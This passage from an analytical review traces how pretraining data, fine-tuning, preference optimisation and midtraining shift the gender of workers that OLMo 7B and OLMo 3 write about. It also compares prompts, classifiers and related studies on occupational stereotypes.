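Post-training reversed the direction of the change. In the Tulu 2 mixture, 39% of the gendered words that occurred with occupations were female, compared with an average of about 31% across sectors in Dolma. The mixture was 72% male for computing and mathematics, but 52% female for installation and repair. The installation and repair figure is less surprising given that the study's list for that sector has only six terms, including "restaurateur".

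After fine-tuning, women's share averaged about 44% across the sectors, judging by the published changes. That is near the 39% in the fine-tuning data and far above the base model's 24%, so the model may simply have adapted to that data. However, the base model received different prompts from the other two models, which could account for part of the rise.

A difference in prompts cannot explain the later rise in women's share from the SFT model to the Instruct model, because both received the same prompts. Women's share in the Instruct model averaged about 64% across the sectors, higher than in Dolma or the Tulu 2 mixture. UltraFeedback also leaned male, with an average imbalance of 12.8% in the accepted answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones, so a model that merely copied the accepted answers would not have favoured women.

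But preference optimisation also trains a model to move away from the rejected answers, so a small difference between the two sets can have a large effect. In theory, if two answers differ only in the worker's gender, training ends with

odds after = odds before × (preference odds)^(1/β)

At its limit, preference training multiplies the odds that a model writes about a woman by the preference odds raised to the power 1/β. The preference odds are the odds that the answer about a woman is the accepted one, and β controls how closely the model must stay to its starting point. Suppose the answer about a woman is accepted 54% of the time and β is 0.1, a common value. The preference odds are then 1.17, and their tenth power is about 5, so a model that previously wrote about a woman 40% of the time would do so 77% of the time. Real training usually stops short of this limit, and real answers differ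 in many other ways, so the example shows only that male-leaning data can produce a female-leaning model. The study suggests that the rejected answers, which were more stereotyped, pushed the model towards women.

The increase was very uneven. Compared with Dolma, women's share rose by 51 points in architecture and engineering and 52 in life and social science, but only by 10 in construction and 7 in installation and repair. Engineering and construction were both strongly male in Dolma, but in the Instruct model engineers were mostly women while construction workers were still mostly men. The odds ratio between cleaning and construction rose from about 7 in Dolma to 15, while the ratio between cleaning and engineering fell from 4.6 to 1.9. The Instruct model therefore strengthened some of the corpus's associations and weakened others, which neither average in the first table shows.

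### OLMo 3 through four stages

Gadhia and colleagues examined the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 as a base model and after each of its three stages of post-training. They prompted these four models for short narratives about workers in 15 occupations, with or without a university degree. In the part of the study most relevant here, the prompt left the worker's gender open. Each model wrote 20 narratives for each of the 30 profiles at each of four temperatures, for a total of 9,600 across the four models. Another language model, Flan-T5-XL, then classified each worker as male, female or of no stated gender.

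| Stage | Odds of a female worker, relative to the base model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 |
| Preference optimisation | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 |

Fine-tuning accounts for most of the change. The estimates keep rising through the two later stages, but the intervals overlap heavily, and the study reports no direct test between post-training stages. In OLMo 7B, by contrast, preference optimisation raised women's average share by about 17 points, compared with 19 for fine-tuning, although the change of prompts may account for part of the 19.

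Temperature affected the worker's gender almost as much as training did. The fitted odds of a female worker at a temperature of 1 are about 0.4 times those at 0.2. Three of the four temperatures were below 1, so the combined results overstate how often OLMo 3 would make a worker female at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The comparison between stages is less affected because every stage used the same temperatures.

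The fine-tuning data do not readily explain the rise. They contain 2,412,130 female words and 2,239,724 male ones, a female surplus of 7.7%, but most occupations in the data lean male, including most of the 15 in the experiment. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that neither pattern can account for the size of the shift.

However, they took workers' gender from the users' instructions, not from the responses that fine-tuning teaches the model to write. If the invented workers in those responses are usually women, the fine-tuned model could have copied that pattern. Counting workers' gender only in responses with invented workers would test this.

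Another measurement of the same four versions shows that post-training also makes answers less varied. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* asked for arbitrary choices, such as a popular butterfly, and then asked again in 30 everyday scenarios. Between the base model and the version after reinforcement learning, the share of questions with a favourite answer that stayed the same across the scenarios rose from 9.8% to 12.6%, while the share with a favourite that did not stay the same rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. If the same happens with gender, some of the increase in female workers may depend on the wording of the prompt. This is untested, because the study did not cover gender and Gadhia and colleagues used one basic prompt.

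### Why the ranking can stay the same

Post-training can raise women's share in every occupation while leaving the stereotypes in place. Suppose a base model portrays 5% of carpenters, 40% of programmers and 95% of nurses as women. If post-training multiplies the odds that a worker is a woman by 3.14 in each occupation, the shares become 14%, 68% and 98%. Women's average share rises from 47% to 60%, but the order of the occupations and the odds ratio between any two of them stay the same.

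In OLMo 3, the differences between occupations were far larger than the effect of training. The odds of a female worker were 7.4 times as high for nurses as for artists, and 0.006 times as high for carpenters as for artists. The odds for nurses were more than 1,000 times those for carpenters, while post-training as a whole multiplied the odds by about three.

These figures come from a regression with one coefficient for each stage and one for each occupation, but none for combinations of the two. It assumes that the odds ratios between occupations are the same at every stage, so it can't show that the base model's stereotypes persist. The evidence for that is in the shares for individual occupations, where the most male-dominated jobs remained the least likely to have a female worker. The assumption can also fail, as it does for OLMo 7B, where the odds of a female worker rose about 17-fold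 from the base model to the Instruct model for engineering, but only about 5-fold for construction.

The same pattern appears in models whose training data are secret. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) had ten assistants each write 75 stories for each of 106 occupations. Women were at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, and men in only five. Yet for all ten models, the ranking of occupations by the gender of their characters was closer to people's ratings of how male each job seems than to US employment figures. For Llama 3.2, Kendall's tau was 0.70 with the ratings and 0.64 with the employment figures. Part of this difference may arise because the employment figures sometimes give several occupations, such as writers and authors, a single number and so cannot rank them.

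Chen and colleagues suggest that post-training caused the surplus of women, because GPT-2 XL, which had no post-training, made 82% of its protagonists male. This is weak evidence by itself, since GPT-2 XL is also much older and smaller, and was trained on different text. The OLMo studies provide a better test because they compare versions of one model.

Post-training may increase the number of women in a model's stories much more than it increases the rate at which the model chooses women for jobs. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of ten open models, including the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, on a task of choosing between two job applicants. Post-training raised the rate at which models chose women by only 1.1 percentage points on average, and by 0.5 points when one outlier was excluded. It had a larger effect on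 age, lowering the rate at which models chose older applicants by 3.6 points. The applicants' names already indicated their gender, so the models did not have to invent it, as they do in stories. A developer who measured only stories could therefore greatly overestimate the effect of post-training on hiring.

### Why the two base models disagree

The OLMo 7B base model under-represents women compared with both Dolma and the US workforce. The OLMo 3 base model instead over-represents women compared with the workforce in nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia and colleagues examined. They chose their final 15 occupations partly by how the base model behaved, which could have exaggerated the skew, but that selection cannot explain a skew across nearly all 84. Both studies compare their models with US employment figures, so the choice of reference does not explain why their results differ.

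The prompts could explain the difference between the results. OLMo 7B continued short openings such as "The carpenter works". OLMo 3 received a long description of a narrative about the worker's background, aspirations and challenges, with an offer to "fill in any missing details (for example: name, gender, ethnicity)". Text that follows such a description may well contain more women than text in general. If so, each base model could have learned its corpus correctly, and the studies would have measured different contexts.

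The studies also identified gender differently. For OLMo 7B, only words on a list counted, so a text about "Maria" without pronouns was excluded, as was one about a woman and her husband. The classifier used for OLMo 3 could use names. In tests on narratives with a stated gender, it agreed in 90.5% of cases, chose the other gender in 5.5% and found no gender in the rest. Even if every reversal had labeled a man as a woman, this would have affected only about 11% of the men in a test set that was half male. At that rate, a true female share of 30% would be measured as about 38%. Women's share averaged 24% across sectors in the OLMo 7B base model, while the median in the occupations that Chen and colleagues matched to US employment figures was about 53%. The classifier alone is therefore unlikely to explain the disagreement, unless it performs much worse on text from a base model.

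OLMo 3 was also trained on a new corpus, Dolma 3, whose developers gave more weight to scientific and technical pages and repeated the web pages they rated highest up to seven times. The model then went through "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve particular skills. Ettinger and colleagues report that about 57% of those tokens were synthetic (written or rewritten by other models or programs) and 6% were instruction data. The OLMo 3 "base" model was therefore already trained on the kind of text normally used in post-training.

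Some of the synthetic text came from GPT-4o mini, one of the assistants that wrote mostly about women in the story experiment. Such text could plausibly introduce a preference for women into a base model, especially since the pronoun experiment with Pythia showed that text near the end of training can have a large effect. But GPT-4o mini contributed multiple-choice questions, and much of the other synthetic text was mathematics and code. Ettinger and colleagues tested the effect of midtraining on skills such as mathematics and coding, but not on gender.

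These explanations are compatible, and the published results do not show which matters most. Other recent work on open models does little to settle the question. Studies that count associations in a model's training corpus have looked at diseases, food and clothing, and the popularity of people and places, but not at gender in occupations. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* has a promising design, with three types of model each trained from scratch on three known corpora of 89 billion tokens. Counting occupations in those corpora would show whether different models exaggerate the same text to different degrees, but the study tested for other biases, such as those in opioid prescribing.

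The missing OLMo experiments need no new training. Giving both base models both sets of prompts and classifying all the output in the same way would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method. Testing OLMo 3 just before and just after midtraining would show whether the synthetic text matters. Finding out whether OLMo 3 amplifies anything also requires counting its occupations in Dolma 3. The developers have released a 150-billion-token sample of the pretraining mix and a 10-billion-token sample of the midtraining mix, and a first count on these would take much less computation than a search of the full six trillion tokens.
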